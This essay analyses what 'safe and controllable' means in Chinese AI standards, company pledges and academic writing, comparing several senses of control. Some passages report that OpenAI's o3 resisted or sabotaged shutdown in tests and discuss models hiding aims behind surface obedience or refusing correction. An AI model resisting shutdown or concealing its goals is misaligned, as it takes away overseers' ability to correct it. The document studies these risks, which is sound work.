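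The 90 percent mark applies to the model's answers before any filter removes or changes them. A company whose model falls short can't reach the mark by adding a list of banned words. It has to train the model to avoid unsafe answers, and the drafters suggest fine-tuning on examples that human annotators have checked for safety. Content compliance in this sense resembles alignment, with the state choosing many of the values. Even so, a model can meet the mark when up to 100 of 1,000 unfiltered answers contain one of the risks.

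### What a pass leaves out

None of these checks involves ordering the model to stop, so passing them is no evidence that it would obey. The English translation of the standard does not contain the word "controllable".

Two clauses come near the operational sense. One requires providers to monitor user input for attacks and to have emergency measures for the model. The other requires them to keep backups and a recovery strategy for models, data and tools, "with a focus on ensuring business continuity". This second clause is about keeping a service running, and an operator would need a different plan to keep a dangerous model switched off.

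In its 2024 test, TC260 told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and to watch for the use of AI to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons. It also told them to assess the supply chain of their chips, software and computing power, especially whether supplies would continue. The 2025 standard omits both clauses, which came closest to the human-control and procurement senses of "safe and controllable", and is mostly about content, data and users.

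They may have divided the work, since TC260 had meanwhile added self-replicating AI to its framework. Still, a company preparing a filing now has pass marks for forbidden answers but only guidance on runaway models. The 2024 clause that providers lost had no pass mark either and served only as a reminder.

Newer content rules require AI-generated material to carry a label that users can see and another in the file's metadata, according to the Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). Companies also have to submit material on their labels when they file. The CAC released the measures on 14 March 2025 with a mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, and both took effect on 1 September, according to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025).

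In 2026 the filing system also spread to new products. The 133 services that companies filed in September and October include three that run on mobile phones and one that imitates human companionship. For models that run on a user's device, the 2025 standard requires a safety module that reviews output and keeps logs, so that content rules still apply when the phone is offline. The CAC still files services under the "interim" Measures of 2023.

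### How Guo and Zhang measured anquan

In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), Ruiyi Guo of Beijing Foreign Studies University and Bodong Zhang of the Geneva Graduate Institute argue that governments use the same words for different things. They compared official texts on AI from the European Union, the United States and China, all from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, the American Executive Order 14110 and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

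A program split the texts into "tokens", which are single words or set phrases such as "high risk". It then moved a window of 15 tokens along each text and recorded which tokens appeared in the window together. For each pair, Guo and Zhang calculated how much more often the two met than chance would predict. The measure, normalised pointwise mutual information, is

NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂ P(x, y)

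where P is the share of windows that contain a word or a pair. The result is 0 if two words meet as often as chance predicts, and 1 if neither ever appears without the other. For example, 135 windows in the Chinese texts contain "stability" (稳定, *wending*), and 128 of them also contain *anquan*. *Anquan* appears in 2,294 windows out of a total of about 6,200, a figure that one can work out from the published scores. Chance would put the two words together in about 50 windows. The real number is 2.56 times that, and the formula gives 1.36 ÷ 5.60, or 0.242.

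Guo and Zhang then drew a network of words for each jurisdiction, linking words that tend to appear together. A word's degree centrality is the share of the other words it is linked to. Its eigenvector centrality also reflects how well connected those linked words are. Guo and Zhang read degree centrality as a sign of what a government sees as the problem, and eigenvector centrality as a sign of the means it uses to govern.

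| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most connected word (degree) | "High risk", 0.367 | "Risk", 0.388 | *Anquan*, 0.286 |
| Highest eigenvector score | "Conformity assessment", 0.455 | "Education", 0.437 | "Generated content", 0.484 |
| Closest neighbour of "safety" or *anquan* (NPMI) | "Health", 0.517 | "Robustness", 0.383 | "Stability", 0.242 |

The study concludes that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to make reliable, and China as infrastructure that must stay in line with the political order. Because "stability" ranks first among the words neighbouring *anquan*, it calls the term "operationally synonymous with the maintenance of social order". It also argues that the three governments are not regulating the same thing, so technical adjustment alone cannot align their rules.

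### Is anquan a synonym for social order?

The Interim Measures give the conclusion some support, because Article 4 forbids content that undermines "social stability" and the test puts political content first. The network figures support it less than Guo and Zhang suggest.

Words that often appear near each other aren't necessarily synonyms. "Health" is the closest neighbour of "safety" in the EU texts, presumably because lawyers write "health and safety", but the two words have different meanings. An official who lists national security and social stability together probably does so because they are different aims.

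The score for "stability" also rests on very few sentences. Each appearance of a word falls into 15 successive windows, so the 135 windows for "stability" amount to about nine appearances in all the Chinese texts. The American result for "robustness" is weaker still, because its 15 windows amount to a single appearance. "Health", by contrast, appears 83 times in the EU texts.

"Stability" does not always refer to society either. The Interim Measures use the word twice. In Article 4 it means social stability, but Article 13 requires providers to offer "safe, stable and continuous" (安全、稳定、持续) services, where it means that the service should run reliably. If the Measures are among the texts, as they probably are, the program counted both uses as the same link between *anquan* and "stability". Guo and Zhang do not print the nine sentences, so a reader would have to look them up to check.

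Guo and Zhang also describe *anquan* as a "super-node" that bridges technical matters and political aims. But "safety" or *anquan* has the same degree score in all three networks, 0.2857, which means it links to 14 of the 49 other words. *Anquan* leads the Chinese list because the other Chinese words have fewer links. Guo and Zhang's method may also have helped, since they kept some links for a few protected words, including "safety", that their ordinary filter would have removed. Betweenness, the usual measure of a bridge, is how often a word lies on the shortest path between two others. In their appendix, *anquan* scores 0.051, far below "R&D" at 0.298 and "algorithm" at 0.286.

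The score of 0.484 has a simpler explanation than control over the flow of information. The main table gives the top term as "generated content" (生成内容), but the appendix gives "generation/synthesis" (生成合成) with the same score, followed by "identifier", "content", "add" and "service provider". These terms closely match the labelling measures of 2025, under which service providers add identifiers to generated and synthetic content. Labelling lets viewers know that a machine made a video but doesn't change the video. The cluster probably reflects this one regulation. *Anquan* scores only 0.014 on the same measure, so it has little connection with the cluster that is supposed to show what China means by it.

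CSET's introduction to TC260's 2024 test notes that regulators in many countries recognise some of its risks, such as biased algorithms, leaks of personal data and breaches of copyright, while the questions on China's political system and history are specific to China. A European regulator would understand most of the list and object to part of it, so the rules themselves also don't show that governments lack a common aim.

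### Which texts, and where kekong is

The choice of texts matters a great deal when there are so few words. About 6,200 windows means about 6,200 tokens, or a handful of short documents. The EU figure is about 7,400, but the AI Act alone is many times longer, so the program must have discarded most words before counting. A window of 15 surviving tokens may therefore cover several sentences rather than the single clause Guo and Zhang had in mind. They name only one of their Chinese documents, so nobody can check how the mix of documents affected the result. They warn that their texts capture one period and show how governments write about AI rather than what officials do.

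*Kekong* ("controllable") appears in none of Guo and Zhang's tables. This is odd, since at least one likely source, the "AI Plus" opinions of 2025, lists "safe and controllable" among its principles. The word "release" ranked among the 20 nearest neighbours of *anquan* with three appearances close to it, so three would have been enough for *kekong* too. The program may have treated *anquan kekong* as a single phrase, which Guo and Zhang's dictionary of more than 200 policy terms allowed, or the texts may hardly use it. Either way, their study offers evidence about *anquan* but not about what "controllable" means.

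Adding the texts of 2026 would probably change the list of neighbouring words. TC260's framework now has a principle on preventing loss of control, and the ministries' opinions on agents are about permissions and intervention. "Stability" appears only nine times, so one new document of moderate length could put "loss of control" or "agent" above it. The political vocabulary would remain, because the Interim Measures and the labelling rules are still in force.

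A count of *kekong* by document is less ambitious and easier to check. The word does not appear in the Interim Measures, and "controllable" does not appear in the English translations of the 2024 test or the 2025 standard. Xi uses *kekong* in a speech and TC260 uses it in a framework, but neither is binding on companies. The content rules show what officials include in *anquan*, but the absence of *kekong* from those rules is evidence against reading it as the officials' word for censorship.

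## What companies write

No content rule requires a company to call its chatbot controllable, so companies that use the word do so by choice. Two of China's best-known founders used it on the same morning, 17 September 2018, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

At the 2018 World Artificial Intelligence Conference, Robin Li, the founder of the search company Baidu, said that a true AI company needs AI thinking, AI abilities and AI ethics. The first of his four ethical principles was that "the highest principle of AI is to be safe and controllable" (AI 的最高原则是安全可控), as quoted in CDA数据分析师's compilation of speeches, *2018 世界人工智能大会部分嘉宾演讲内容整理分享* (2018). The others were more equal access to technology, AI that teaches people instead of replacing them, and more freedom and possibilities for humankind. Li did not define "safe and controllable". The closest he came was a warning that widely connected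 data could make privacy problems more pressing. He then asked companies to take safety and ethics into their "blood".

Pony Ma, the head of Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat, had earlier asked whether AI could become knowable, controllable, available and reliable (可知、可控、可用、可靠). Under "controllable" he asked how to keep AI from harming individuals or humanity as a whole, and whether particular people must still bear responsibility for the decisions AI makes. Unlike Li, who joined safety and control, Ma used *anquan* under a separate heading, "reliable", where he asked whether AI could repair its own flaws fast enough to be safe and stable.

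### The audience in Shanghai

Both men had reason to choose words that officials would like. Ma mentioned in his speech that Li Qiang, then Shanghai's Party secretary and now premier, had just read out a letter of congratulation from Xi. The State Council had used *anquan kekong* in its AI plan the year before.

Robin Li's claim that safety and controllability came first was apparently his own rather than taken from official usage. The government's expert committee ranked them fifth the next year.

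The word does not appear in the compiled speeches of three others who spoke in the same hall: Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba; Lei Jun of the phone maker Xiaomi; and the founder of SenseTime, a company known for face recognition. Ma said that people did not abolish aviation when early aircraft crashed, and that governments should worry about whether roads are safe and leave the fate of the taxi trade to the market. Four months earlier, Huawei's cloud business had promised AI that customers could afford, use well and use with peace of mind (用得起、用得好、用得放心). According to Huanqiu's *华为云郑叶来:让AI用得起、用得好、用得放心* (2018), the cloud business's president said that Huawei would not obtain customers' data illegally or sell it.

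Press reports also led with topics other than control. *AI to Drive Modernization, Baidu CEO Robin Li Says at WAIC* (Lv, 2018) opened with Li's forecast that AI would drive modernisation. *Tencent's Pony Ma Calls For New AI Safeguards at Global Industry Forum* (Xu, 2018) opened with Ma's call for new security methods. Ma had warned that Chinese criminals were already using AI to hide viruses and target their scams more precisely, which is a danger from people misusing AI rather than from AI out of control.

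### Baidu and the self-driving car

Baidu soon applied the phrase to a product. On 16 October 2018 the Partnership on AI, an international group of companies and civil society organisations, announced Baidu as its first Chinese member (Partnership on AI, 2018). The English and Chinese versions of the announcement both give Baidu's view that companies must take measures to ensure AI's "safety and controllability" (安全性及可控性). The announcement's example is Apollo, Baidu's open platform for self-driving cars, for which Baidu had published a safety report in July 2018 with recommended practices for cars in large-scale production.

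The announcement uses "safe and controllable" in the operational sense. The system is a car, and the danger is an accident or, in the announcement's words, AI's "unintended consequences". Engineers can turn such a principle into conditions to check, such as how quickly a car must return control to its driver, but the announcement lists none.

The Chinese version also illustrates the problem with *anquan* that Xingyu Zhao describes. In English, Baidu's first principle for autonomous driving is "safety and security". Since *anquan* is already used for "safety", the Chinese translation uses 保障 (*baozhang*) for "security", which usually means a guarantee or safeguard. A Chinese reader is unlikely to guess that *baozhang* might include protecting the car from hackers.

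Even then, Baidu did not use the phrase consistently. In the same announcement, its president, Ya-Qin Zhang, said developers should consider safety, fairness and transparency from the start of every project. Controllability is not on his list in either language, although Li had called it part of the highest principle only a month earlier.

Li turned to the state for more exact rules. In March 2019, speaking as a member of China's national political advisory body, he called for government-led planning and research on AI ethics, according to Xinhua's *Baidu CEO wants ethics research in AI strengthened* (2019). A company might say this to please officials or to have its competitors follow the same rules.

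### Tencent: responsible or in charge

Ma's second question, about who bears responsibility, gives "controllable" a meaning that the four senses of *kekong* do not quite cover. The owner of a self-driving lorry may be responsible for a crash, and have to pay for it, even though nobody was in control or could have prevented it once the lorry was moving.

His four qualities changed in their English versions. *Business leaders have their say on AI* (Zhang, 2018), a short China Daily report, translated them as "known, controlled, available and reliable". *These rules could save humanity from the threat of rogue AI* (World Economic Forum, 2019), an essay published in May with Tencent's own illustrations, gave a fuller account. It presented the questions as principles under the acronym ARCC, for available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable. Controllable moved from second place to last,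 and it now meant that human beings are "in-charge. Always."

That is a stronger commitment than anything in Ma's Chinese speech, and it clearly belongs to the human-control sense. But the next lines weaken it. The writer argues that worries about a general AI wiping out humanity should not stop people from pursuing new technology, as long as the benefits "substantially outweigh" the risks and people take precautions against foreseeable ones. That condition allows some loss of control if the gains are large enough, which contradicts "always". The essay includes no test to settle the matter, and its writer classes the whole framework with social conventions and self-regulation, at the lightest end of a range that extends to criminal and international law.

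The essay also calls for AI to protect "political security", a term that Chinese officials connect with the Party's hold on power. It lists this under "reliable", next to privacy, and not under "controllable", which is some evidence against the idea that "controllable" is a polite word for censorship.

By then Tencent had a rival slogan, "technology for good" (科技向善). On 6 May 2019 Ma Huateng said he hoped it would become the company's vision and mission (陈超, 2019, *马化腾再谈“科技向善”*). Like Xi's speeches, the slogan put more emphasis on what technology should achieve than on keeping it in check.

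### Alibaba: many measures, no threshold

Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, has six principles for AI, including "safe and reliable" (安全可靠) and "trustworthy and controllable" (可信可控). The government's 2021 Ethical Norms contain the second pair in reverse order. *Alibaba's CTO On Everything You Wanted To Know About AI Ethics*, an interview on Alibaba's news site Alizila, gives that pair in English as "being trustable and accountable". The translator may have chosen "accountable" because it is close to Ma's question about responsibility, but an English reader would not learn that Alibaba had promised control. Cheng Li, the technology chief, came closest to discussing control when he said that the opacity of deep learning makes human intervention harder. His main example was a shopping algorithm that favours bestsellers over small merchants.

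Alibaba's *2026 阿里巴巴環境、社會和治理報告*, its environmental, social and governance report for the year to 31 March 2026, still includes the principles. Alibaba says it built its AI governance system with reference to the United Nations' Global Digital Compact and Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. The report describes far more engineering than Baidu or Tencent did in 2018.

Some of the measures give the operator control over what a model says. Alibaba trains its models to prefer safer answers so that they align with "human values and compliance boundaries" (人類價值觀與合規邊界), a phrase that combines ethics with the law much as TC260 does. Its test framework, S-Eval, sorts risks into 8 dimensions and 102 types. Alibaba has also released a guardrail, a separate model that screens questions and answers. It gives a reason when it blocks something, and an operator can change its rules without retraining it.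 Another technique reads a model's internal state while it is working and stops harmful text before the user sees any.

Other measures limit what an agent can do. OpenSandbox, which Alibaba has also released publicly, runs an agent in isolation and restricts its access to networks and computing resources. Alibaba has a commercial use for such limits because in March 2026 its office software unit, DingTalk, launched Wukong, a platform on which several agents carry out long tasks for businesses. Alibaba does not say whether Wukong runs inside OpenSandbox.

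Alibaba has also published a guide to how its models should behave. Unlike TC260's framework, the guide includes a way to resolve conflicts between instructions. But Alibaba's annual account doesn't give the order of priority, so readers can't tell from it whether a command to stop outranks the task a user has set.

Alibaba does not say what result would keep a model from release, although elsewhere in the same document it gives details of how it enforces other rules. It blacklisted 48 suppliers during the year and referred 37 cases of employee corruption to the judicial authorities. Security experts can veto the design of a cloud product. For AI, Alibaba describes an ethics review that covers the weights, data and code of open-source projects, because these are hard to trace once they have spread. By the end of March 2026 it had released more than 400 of its Qwen models as open source. It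 does not say how many releases the review delayed or refused.

Alibaba describes one exercise that comes close to testing control. Engineers physically disconnected the network to whole buildings at two data centres, in Zhangbei and Nantong, and restored services within minutes. This is operational control, but its aim is to keep services running. Alibaba describes no drill in which staff shut down a model that resists.

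The table compares the companies' texts. "Closest sense" again refers to the four senses of *kekong*.

| Text | Chinese wording | English wording | Closest sense | Test or procedure attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, Li's speech, 2018 | 安全可控, the "highest principle" | No company version | Open; the passage turns to privacy | None |
| Baidu, joining Partnership on AI, 2018 | 安全性及可控性 | "Safety and controllability" | Operational | Safety report on self-driving cars |
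| Tencent, Ma's speech, 2018 | 可控, one of four questions | "Controlled" in China Daily | Human-control, mixed with responsibility | None |
| Tencent's ARCC, World Economic Forum, 2019 | Not in the essay | "Controllable" | Human-control | None; precautions in general |
| Alibaba, Xiaomi and SenseTime, founders' speeches, 2018 | Absent | No company version | None | None |
| Huawei Cloud, slogan, 2018 | Absent | No company version | None | Promises about customers' data |
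| Alibaba, six principles | 可信可控 | "Trustable and accountable" | Open; the English suggests responsibility | Ethics committee |
| Alibaba, annual account, 2026 | 可信可控 | Not on the matching web page | Content and operational, judging by the measures | Ethics review, S-Eval, sandbox, certification; no release threshold |

### What happens in translation

None of these English versions changes "controllable" to "aligned." Baidu's translators kept the word, Tencent's essay strengthened it, and Alibaba's translators replaced it. Alibaba discusses alignment elsewhere in the same document, as a stage of training.

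Translating *anquan* as "safety" can mislead foreign readers more than omitting *kekong* does. Alibaba's English web page *Business integrity* lists a certificate for its Qwen models under the heading "AI safety compliance". Qwen was among the first to earn this "enhanced-level" certificate under GB/T 45654-2025, the national standard for generative AI, which sets pass marks for chatbots' answers. An investor who knows the American debate might mistakenly suppose that Qwen had been tested for dangerous abilities.

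### State language or engineering principle

The companies could be repeating the state's word "controllable" to reassure regulators and customers who work for the government. Li's undefined "highest principle", spoken to an audience that included senior officials, fits this explanation well. So does Alibaba's use of the word in Chinese but not in English. Tencent fits less well, since a company that only wanted to please Beijing had little reason to make a stronger promise to the World Economic Forum's readers. Tencent may have wanted to reassure those readers too, which would make the word public relations for both audiences.

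The other reading is that the word guides engineers. Baidu's safety report and Alibaba's sandbox are evidence that some Chinese engineers work on control in the operational sense, but not that the slogan caused the work. Alibaba lists its six principles in a single sentence and never says which measure serves which principle. Customers would also want an agent that can't freely access their files, whatever Alibaba's principles were.

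Documents that link the word "controllable" to a decision would help show whether it affects what companies do. A company might write, for example, that a controllable agent and all its copies must stop within a set number of seconds, and then report that a model had failed. The evidence would be most convincing if a company held back a model for not stopping when ordered, even though it had passed the state's content test, because no filing rule would have required the delay. Tests of models used only inside a company would also be strong evidence, because the Interim Measures exempt such models. If the slogan appeared in every annual report while the tests stayed the same, that would suggest it has little effect.

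Companies can work on control without using the word. In April 2024 the World Digital Technology Academy issued two standards for testing the security of AI. *The State of AI Safety in China* (Concordia AI, 2024) reports that employees of Ant Group, the payments company, mainly wrote the one on large language models. The other, on generative AI applications, contains five tests for "excessive agency", which means roughly that a system does more than anyone intended. That is an operational failure of control. Baidu, Tencent and Ant were among the many companies that wrote or reviewed the standards, as were OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies may also keep their procedures secret so that rivals or attackers can't study them. Alibaba's publications are also little evidence about Moonshot, DeepSeek or Zhipu, which are younger companies that mainly build models.

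Concordia AI found in 2024 that the safety projects of Chinese industry associations dealt mainly with content and data security rather than the most advanced models. The joint pledge of December 2024, which now has 22 signatories, contains commitments on risk management, transparency, frontier safety research, and the *anquan* of models, data and infrastructure. The word "controllable" does not appear in these headings.

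*人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, advises companies to decide on their red lines and on how much risk they will accept from frontier models. The academy is a state research institute that drafted the pledge. The report cites Alibaba's compliance points for personal information, content, models and intellectual property as an example of red lines. For frontier risk, it cites OpenAI, which ties a model's release to graded levels of danger. The academy thanked Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu for their help with the study, so it would probably have cited a Chinese company's threshold for frontier risk if it had known of a public one.

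## What research institutes write

The bilingual *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), includes an entry on loss of control of AI by Li Qiang, a military lawyer who shares the Chinese premier's name. Li found that Chinese literature had no established definition of the term, so he wrote his own. He dated the entry 28 December 2025. By then the State Council had been asking for controllable AI for eight years, and both existing editions of TC260's framework discussed AI escaping human control.

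### A definition in two halves

Li starts from the everyday meaning of "control", which is to direct something and keep it within bounds. This requires an accurate view of what it is doing and a way to correct it. Anything short of that is loss of control (失控). He proposes that an AI system is out of control if either it cannot run according to the goals people intend or people cannot effectively supervise its operation and intervene.

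Either condition is enough for a system to be out of control by Li's definition. Suppose a warehouse uses an AI system to keep its shelves stocked, but the system has learned to maximise the number of orders and buys ten times too many batteries. It is already out of control, even though the manager can switch it off at any time. A system that orders exactly what it should is also out of control if it works so fast that nobody can check or cancel an order before the goods leave the supplier.

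Foreign researchers would call the battery case a failure of alignment. None of the four senses of *kekong* covers such a failure, but Li's definition of loss of control does. By his definition, people do not control an AI system that pursues the wrong goals, even if they can stop it.

The definition is also very broad. Li sets no minimum severity, so a program that mistranslates a menu arguably meets the definition. Li doesn't say whose intentions matter, so a scammer's chatbot that does what the scammer wants would count as controlled. Still, the definition is easier to use than the scenario Li takes from version 2.0 of TC260's framework, in which AI becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control. An engineer can check whether a system has departed from its goal, but has no agreed way to check for self-awareness.

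Li lists two narrower uses of the term. One, from a white paper on agents, refers to an agent leaving its set course because of a mismatched objective, badly managed resources or drift as it evolves, with unpredictable physical consequences. The other refers to loss of control over knowledge, when terrorists learn from a model how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. In that case the model may do what its user asks, and the user may be able to stop it at any moment, but the authorities have lost control of information. The meaning of *shikong*, like that of *kekong*, depends on the noun it is used with.

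The measures Li copies from version 2.0 include a rare official use of *kekong* to describe content. Under these measures, guardrails should ensure that generated content is controllable, compliant and safe. "Controllable" probably means predictable here, rather than politically acceptable, because "compliant" is a separate item in the list and the same sentence also covers blocking output that does not meet expectations.

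### Two tests from the law of war

Li borrows two tests that international lawyers use to decide when a state controls fighters who are not its own soldiers. Under "overall control", a state controls an armed group if it finances, trains, equips or supports the group and also organises, coordinates or plans its military actions. "Effective control" is stricter and requires proof that the state gave direct orders for particular acts. The International Court of Justice applied the stricter test in 1986 to American support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. A United Nations tribunal adopted the looser one in 1999, in the case of the Bosnian Serb Duško Tadić. Li says both tests could apply by analogy, with "the AI system" in place of the armed group.

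He gives no example, but one might be a freight company with an AI agent that books lorries. The company pays for the agent, connects it to booking sites and plans its work each week.

| What happens | Overall control | Effective control | Li's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent chooses a haulier by itself, as intended, and the company could stop it | Yes | No, since nobody ordered that booking | Under control |
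| The company orders the agent to break into a port's scheduling system, and it does | Yes | Yes | Under control |
| The agent breaks in on its own initiative to meet a deadline, and the company could stop it | Yes | No | Lost, because it departed from the intended goals |
| The agent breaks in on its own initiative and ignores an order to stop | Yes, because the company planned and equipped its work | No | Lost on both conditions |

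The overall control test gives the same result in every row, even for an agent that ignores its owner. The effective control test doesn't distinguish an ordinary booking from a break-in that nobody ordered. Neither test matches Li's definition, because lawyers designed them to decide who is responsible for an act after it has happened, while an engineer has to know whether anyone can stop the agent now.

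The choice between the two tests would matter a great deal for liability. If a court required direct orders, a company would be liable for less as it gave its agent more freedom. Unlike the commanders of an armed group, an agent can't stand trial. Under the looser test, a company that equipped an agent and planned its work could not plead that the agent acted alone.

Li teaches at the China University of Political Science and Law and belongs to the Tsinghua centre's working group on AI terms. His definition is not binding, and no ministry has endorsed it in the glossary. It suggests that official documents lacked a definition, since Li looked for one and found only a scenario to adapt.

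### How a state institute uses the word

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which drafted the 2024 safety pledge, is much closer to the regulators. In its January 2026 report, it describes its goal as a "safe, reliable and controllable" future and says companies should pursue it by combining management and technical measures when they develop, deploy and use AI. The academy does not define "controllable" and uses the word for several things.

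The academy reports that most banks run large models on their own machines to make sure that technology bought from outside is *anquan kekong*. The phrase was also applied to banking in 2014, but the remedy no longer depends on who made the product. A bank that runs a foreign model on its own servers keeps its data and can go on working if the supplier cuts the connection.

The academy also applies "controllable" to AI output. Ant Group screens its financial assistant's answers to make them safer and more controllable, and medical assistants look up facts in large knowledge bases for the same purpose. The danger in the medical case is wrong advice to a patient, so a doctor in any country could ask for output that is controllable in this sense.

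The third use concerns the behaviour of the model. The academy writes that once a model has tens of billions of parameters, it may show abilities that no theory predicted and that training cannot precisely limit, which makes its behaviour hard to control. It reports that in tests by Palisade Research, an American group, OpenAI's o3 model refused to shut down in 7 runs out of 100, even though it had been instructed to allow the shutdown. TC260 later left these details out of its box on models that resist shutdown.

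Yao Xu and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) give a very different figure in *全球人工智能治理趋势* ("Trends in global AI governance"). They write that o3 sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 percent of runs when nobody had explicitly told it to cooperate. If both reports describe the same tests, as they probably do, the figures are compatible, and a plain instruction removed most of the resistance. How controllable a model is would then depend partly on what its operator tells it. But even with the instruction, a 7 percent failure rate is high for an order to stop.

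The academy's remedies are mostly tools for operators. It cites a feature of OpenAI's ChatGPT agent that pauses work on an email or bank site when the user leaves. In a smart coal mine, the scheduling model has to output its confidence level and the factors that decided its answer, and a separate set of safety rules then checks the result. The academy says this makes decisions "both intelligent and controllable".

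The academy acknowledges that these tools have limits. A company that builds on someone else's model doesn't know that model's data or parameters, so it can only add filters and knowledge bases afterwards, and these cannot effectively prevent risks inside the model. The academy's answer to those risks is alignment, which it treats as a stage of training. It says developers should teach a model to understand the difference between safe and dangerous requests rather than memorise surface rules. It also recommends tests for deception, such as misleading a model about whether it is in training or in real use.

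Its list of systemic problems ranges from faulty judgement to failed value alignment and "even" technical loss of control. It thus treats loss of control as the extreme case, which may follow when alignment fails. Li, by contrast, counts a system with the wrong goals as out of control. A regulator using Li's definition would record many more incidents.

### Warning lines and red lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, works on limits for the most capable models. Its frontier risk framework, written with Concordia AI, sorts dangers into misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks. *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* ("Changing risks and ethical responses in the age of superintelligence"), a 2026 paper by Yang Qingfeng and colleagues at Fudan, summarises the method but credits it to Concordia AI alone. In that summary, developers identify a risk and set two measurable thresholds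 for it, a yellow line and a red line. They then analyse and evaluate the risk, reduce it, and continue to manage it.

The framework treats accidents and loss of control as separate categories, while Li's definition would put many accidents under loss of control. The framework also treats control as a matter of company procedure, because a threshold has no effect unless someone measures the model and acts on the result. Alibaba's account of its own models lacks this kind of commitment.

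Researchers at the laboratory have also proposed a "45-degree" rule for trustworthy AI. Under this rule, capability and safety should improve at the same rate, along the diagonal of a chart that plots one against the other. The rule resembles the official formula of "equal weight to development and *anquan*", but it is more specific because it implies that developers should hold back when capability exceeds safety. To apply it, they would need a common scale for the two, and nobody has shown how much extra safety a given gain in mathematics or programming requires. The proposal's main term is "trustworthy", and control is one part of trustworthiness.

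Some scientists want governments and companies to agree on red lines for AI's behaviour. The academy reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the Canada-based pioneer of neural networks, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and others called for such lines in a statement they signed in Shanghai in July 2025. The statement came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and foreign scientists. Ya-Qin Zhang, Baidu's former president, was among those who signed an earlier statement from Venice in 2024. A red line restricts what a model does, whoever operates it, so it is closer to a property of the model than a warehouse manager's off switch is.

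The signatories speak for themselves, not their governments. But the academy, a state institute, presents the statement as part of a growing consensus on safety, so it evidently sees no conflict between red lines and official policy.

Yang and colleagues accept that managing risks by steps and thresholds works for ordinary AI. They think it fails for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, because such a system would no longer be a tool with known uses. Part of their evidence is that the European Union missed its deadlines for standards on high-risk AI. The delay shows that standards take time, but it is weak evidence that thresholds would fail once they existed.

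### Whether control is enough without shared values

Chengke Liu, of the School of Foreign Languages at Anhui Agricultural University, and Wei Xu, a psychologist at Zhejiang University, see little conflict between control and values. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) builds on "meaningful human control", a concept from the debate on autonomous weapons that philosophers at Delft in the Netherlands developed further. People have such control if they can understand a system's decisions, intervene effectively, and trace responsibility to a person. Liu and Xu expect this control to keep AI in line with human values, because people set its goals.

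They divide decisions between people and AI according to risk. An AI system may enter data without supervision, but when moderating online content it may only propose decisions, with a person overseeing it. In surgical robots and weapons, it may only assist, and a person decides. They also require that the person's decision take effect, so if a doctor rejects a diagnosis, the system must let her change it and then use her version. They attribute control jointly to the technology, the people and the rules around them.

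Liu and Xu concede that the concept has no universally accepted definition and is not yet part of international humanitarian law. Their chapter is little help in establishing what officials mean by "safe and controllable". The Anhui education authorities funded it, but its main ideas come from the international literature on weapons, and neither scholar writes for a ministry. As in Li's glossary, the precise ideas about control come from the law and ethics of war, where lawyers have had to decide who is responsible for a killing.

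Yao and colleagues are less confident that people can give AI their values. They argue that training a model by scoring its answers may produce only surface obedience, because nobody can see whether the model has adopted the rules or is hiding other aims. They want people to keep final control of systems that affect strategic decisions, as a safeguard in case alignment has failed unnoticed. They would also draw an international red line at systemic loss of control of highly autonomous systems.

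Yao and colleagues also set a higher standard for human control than the speeches do. In the military part of their report, they write that declaring a system to be under human control isn't enough, and that someone must show the control is credible and effective. In many systems that officially keep a person in charge, that person only approves what the machine proposes. The same argument applies to the manager who approves an agent's forged invoice. They do not say what would count as proof, though, and they too use *kekong* in the procurement sense.

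Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, also heads Beijing's AI safety institute. He discussed superintelligence in an interview with a *People's Daily* commentator, and China Daily published excerpts as *Superintelligence development* on 13 February 2026. Zeng expects superintelligence to have its own consciousness and thoughts that people often cannot understand, which would make it less controllable. He thinks training on human feedback, the current way of giving AI human values, would probably not work on it.

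Zeng also does not think that rules imposed from outside would be enough. His ideal is a superintelligence that develops moral intuition, empathy and altruism by itself, so that AI goes from complying with ethics to having morality. He does not extend this to present-day problems such as privacy leaks and disinformation, which developers can handle by repeatedly attacking, defending and evaluating their models.

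If people cannot follow a superintelligence's thoughts, they cannot tell real altruism from a performance, so they would not know whether the ideal had been achieved. This is the deception that Yao and colleagues fear. A machine with its own morality might also have moral reasons to refuse correction. Zeng partly answers these objections by recommending that humanity slow down and make safety the first priority, whereas TC260 puts innovation first.

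Zeng's interview is evidence that the Party's newspaper would print the view that superintelligence may escape control and developers should slow down, but it is not evidence that the leadership agrees. China Daily added its usual note that the views were not necessarily its own, and in Shanghai five months later Xi did not say whether people could control a superintelligence.

Yang and colleagues question the aim itself. They write in their conclusion that the future of humans and machines is not about "who controls whom" (谁控制谁), and propose a contract that both sides keep renegotiating. They argue that a command holds only while the one giving it is stronger, so a superintelligence stronger than people would have no reason to obey them, but might keep an agreement in which it had a say.

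They describe how a system under such a contract would handle a dilemma:

1. The system compares its own errors in predicting a conversation with those of a reference model. If the extra error passes a threshold, it concludes that its existing rules may not fit the situation.
2. Suppose it must break down a door to save someone and also must not damage property. It marks the conflict as both true and false. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so this special label stops the system from deriving an arbitrary action.
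3. It suspends the action, and a small language model explains the conflict in plain words.
4. A committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public decides, and its decision becomes a new rule.

A human committee has the last word, so people still control the system. But elsewhere in the report, a superintelligence has the same vote on changes to the contract as a person who refuses all AI enhancement. These two arrangements are hard to combine. A system that can copy itself might also claim a vote for each copy.

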